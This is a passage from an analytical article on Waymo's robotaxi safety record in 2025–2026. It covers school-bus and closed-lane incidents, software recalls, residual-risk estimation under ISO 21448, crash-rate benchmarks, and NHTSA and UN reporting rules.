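This doesn't by itself show that the update failed. The faulty software had been causing trouble for about eight weeks when Waymo replaced it, and the query came nearly a year later. The fleet's weekly mileage was also growing, from about 2 million miles in October 2025 to over 4 million by the following spring. If the cars drove ten times as far after the update as in those eight weeks, and 60% of the incidents happened in the later period, the rate per mile would have fallen by 85%. School holidays complicate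 this calculation, and it would be better to measure the rate per encounter with a stopped school bus, but nobody outside the company knows how many encounters there were.

Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the incidents also stopped in March, whatever Waymo changed early in 2026 may have worked. But a citation requires one person to record the violation and another to act on it, and the first known event in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation.

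### Unknown scenario or underestimated risk?

Until October 2025, Waymo did not know that the feature meant to protect school buses could cause its vehicles to pass them. Construction zones were a known category from the start, and Waymo's system was supposed to recognise them. In April and May, Waymo did not know how the system would fail, which was at closed ramps or when it had to respond to both cones and another hazard.

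After the repairs, "unknown" describes these hazards much less well. Waymo had described both to the regulator, changed its software and sent the cars back into the same kind of situation. It thereby accepted the remaining risk of a *known* scenario, and for closed lanes the estimate of that risk was evidently too low. ISO 21448 requires an explicit evaluation of this risk, not just a statistical argument.

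Each new incident may have had its own cause. The January bus incident involved a remote agent's mistake, which the November update was never meant to prevent. If the cars that entered closed lanes in October failed for a different reason than the cars in April and May did, then Waymo was meeting new unknown scenarios inside a known type. The same problem of how finely to divide scenarios makes the Good–Turing estimate so unstable. Even so, a company that has just found two separate causes for one kind of dangerous behaviour has good reason to expect a third, and should allow for it when estimating the remaining risk.

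Overconfidence in the cars' perception may have contributed to the closed-lane incidents. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean that the detector assigned high confidence to an open road, or that its confidence was low and the planner proceeded anyway. Waymo has published no confidence scores for these drives. In another recall that spring, the cars could respond wrongly even after at least partly recognizing the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross.

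### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a claim Rivers mentions alongside the recalls. Such comparisons draw on a long driving record. At the pace EVwire reported, Waymo should have passed 300 million driverless miles in August.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers. It builds the benchmark from police records of crashes in the places where it operates and adjusts it for unreported crashes. This benchmark is much fairer than a national average, which would include rural roads that Waymo doesn't use.

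A common objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and that a sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. Waymo says that it makes roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction and error. The objection doesn't make the comparison wrong, since a robotaxi replaces the average driver rather than an ideal one, but it does mean that the 95% should be read as relative to that average driver.

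Three hundred million miles is also too few to compare death rates precisely, because at the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Data from city streets also can't establish how safe the cars are on freeways, because a crash at freeway speed is more likely to kill.

Hogan's criticism is the most relevant to unknown scenarios. In his view, the cars are very good at normal driving but get into trouble when something unexpected happens. He is fairly relaxed about this and expects Waymo to solve the surprises one at a time, "recall by recall". That could take a very long time if the surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

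### How a good average can hide a hazard

A fleet's crash rate covers all of its driving, so it mostly reflects ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.01, which is 95% fewer. Suppose also that each entry into a closed lane carries a 1% chance of a serious crash. The 0.2 and the 1% are invented for this example.

Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, at 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 23 million miles and had 11 incidents in closed lanes. If each incident had a 1% chance of causing a crash, together they would add 0.11 expected crashes, or 0.005 per million miles. That would raise Waymo's crash rate from 0.010 to 0.015 per million miles and shrink its advantage over human drivers from 95% to about 93%, a change few readers of a safety report would notice.

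If each of the 24 incidents in the table had the same 1% chance of ending in a serious crash, there would be a 21% chance that at least one did. The road workers who bear this risk are also different people from the passengers who benefit from a low average crash rate. California's regulator was right to act on the hazard rather than the average, because even a large reduction in ordinary crashes does not make it acceptable to drive through a work zone where the crew believes the lane is closed.

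The hazard in this example has an expected effect on the average, but the actual closed-lane incidents that autumn had no effect on the crash rate because none caused a reported collision. A fleet can go for months without a recorded collision in a scenario where it relies on luck to avoid one.

### Waymo's view of its recalls

Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety as it takes on more complex driving. The filings partly support this. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, its engineers explained the fault within weeks, and it issued the correction before deciding on a recall. It also restricted freeway driving twice before the June recall. A carmaker whose customers own the vehicles couldn't have done this nearly as fast.

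The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety because a company that looks harder for faults, and reports them more readily, will have more recalls. But closed-lane incidents continued after the April measures, the June update and the November update, and that does count against Waymo. Fixing faults quickly helps only if the company can also tell whether the fix has worked.

### Checking the estimate after release

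Under ISO 21448, developers should keep checking after release whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right. This requires the estimate to be a number that driving data could show to be wrong. The claim "meaningfully improved" is too vague for this, because it could still be true after almost any number of incidents.

Suppose Waymo had resumed freeway driving in June with the estimate that its cars would enter a closed lane at most once per 20 million miles driven on all roads. At that rate, it would have expected about 1.15 incidents in the 23 million miles after 1 October, and the chance of four or more would have been only 3%. A fourth incident would therefore have been a strong sign that the estimate was wrong, and the company could have decided in advance to stop freeway driving if one occurred. Because incidents come in clusters, it would be better to count the sites or days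 with incidents instead of the cars involved. The count would then take longer to reach four, but one badly marked closure would not be enough to reach it.

This kind of monitoring needs a reliable count. If Waymo searches its recordings for cones and stop arms with the same detector that failed the first time, it will tend to miss the same scenes. Searching for visibility alerts in Tesla's case would have a similar problem.

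Cameras on Austin's school buses provide a useful independent record because they photograph vehicles that pass the stop arm, whether or not those vehicles detected it. Comparing the district's cases with those Waymo flagged on its own would show how much Waymo's monitoring misses. If Waymo had flagged 15 of the district's 19 cases, for example, it would be catching roughly 79% of them. However, the cameras record only what happens near a bus. Freeway construction zones have no equivalent, so the independent witnesses there are the police and the road crew.

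### What companies must report

NHTSA's main tool for learning about crashes is Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. They must report serious crashes within five days, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or deploy an airbag. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

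Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. One *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), marked "5-Day", describes a freeway crash that injured nobody but left a Waymo needing a tow. Another *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), marked "Monthly", describes a collision with an SUV during a lane change, after which both vehicles could drive away.

The order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction site without hitting anything doesn't fall under it. This may help explain why NHTSA's summary of the first school-bus investigation lists a media report as the prompt and shows no incident reports from the manufacturer.

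The recall rules fill part of the gap, because they cover a safety defect even if it has not caused a crash. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect exists, and its report must describe the defect, the affected vehicles, the events that led to the determination and the remedy. If there is no remedy yet, the manufacturer must amend the report later, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after the flooded-road recall. In the closed-lane report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in one general sentence, and it described them in the amended version of 2 July.

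But the deadline runs only from the date the manufacturer makes its determination. Waymo decided on the school-bus recall 71 days after the first known case, and on the first closed-lane recall 58 days after the first incident in Phoenix. In both cases, it had taken measures on the road well before deciding on a recall. The rules do not require Waymo to publish how many similar incidents it expects after the repair, so outsiders have no estimate to compare with later incidents.

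The UN rules go further on this point. Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without driver supervision, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after the vehicles are on the road. They must report critical incidents, including potential safety gaps as well as collisions, to the authority that approved the system. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, which countries negotiated from 2024, also requires manufacturers to monitor and report on systems in service.

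These regulations don't apply to Waymo's American fleet because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval. Under a rule worded like No. 157, a robotaxi in a closed lane would probably have been reportable as a safety gap in April, before anyone had decided whether it was a defect. Even under such a rule, a manufacturer can only report incidents it has noticed.
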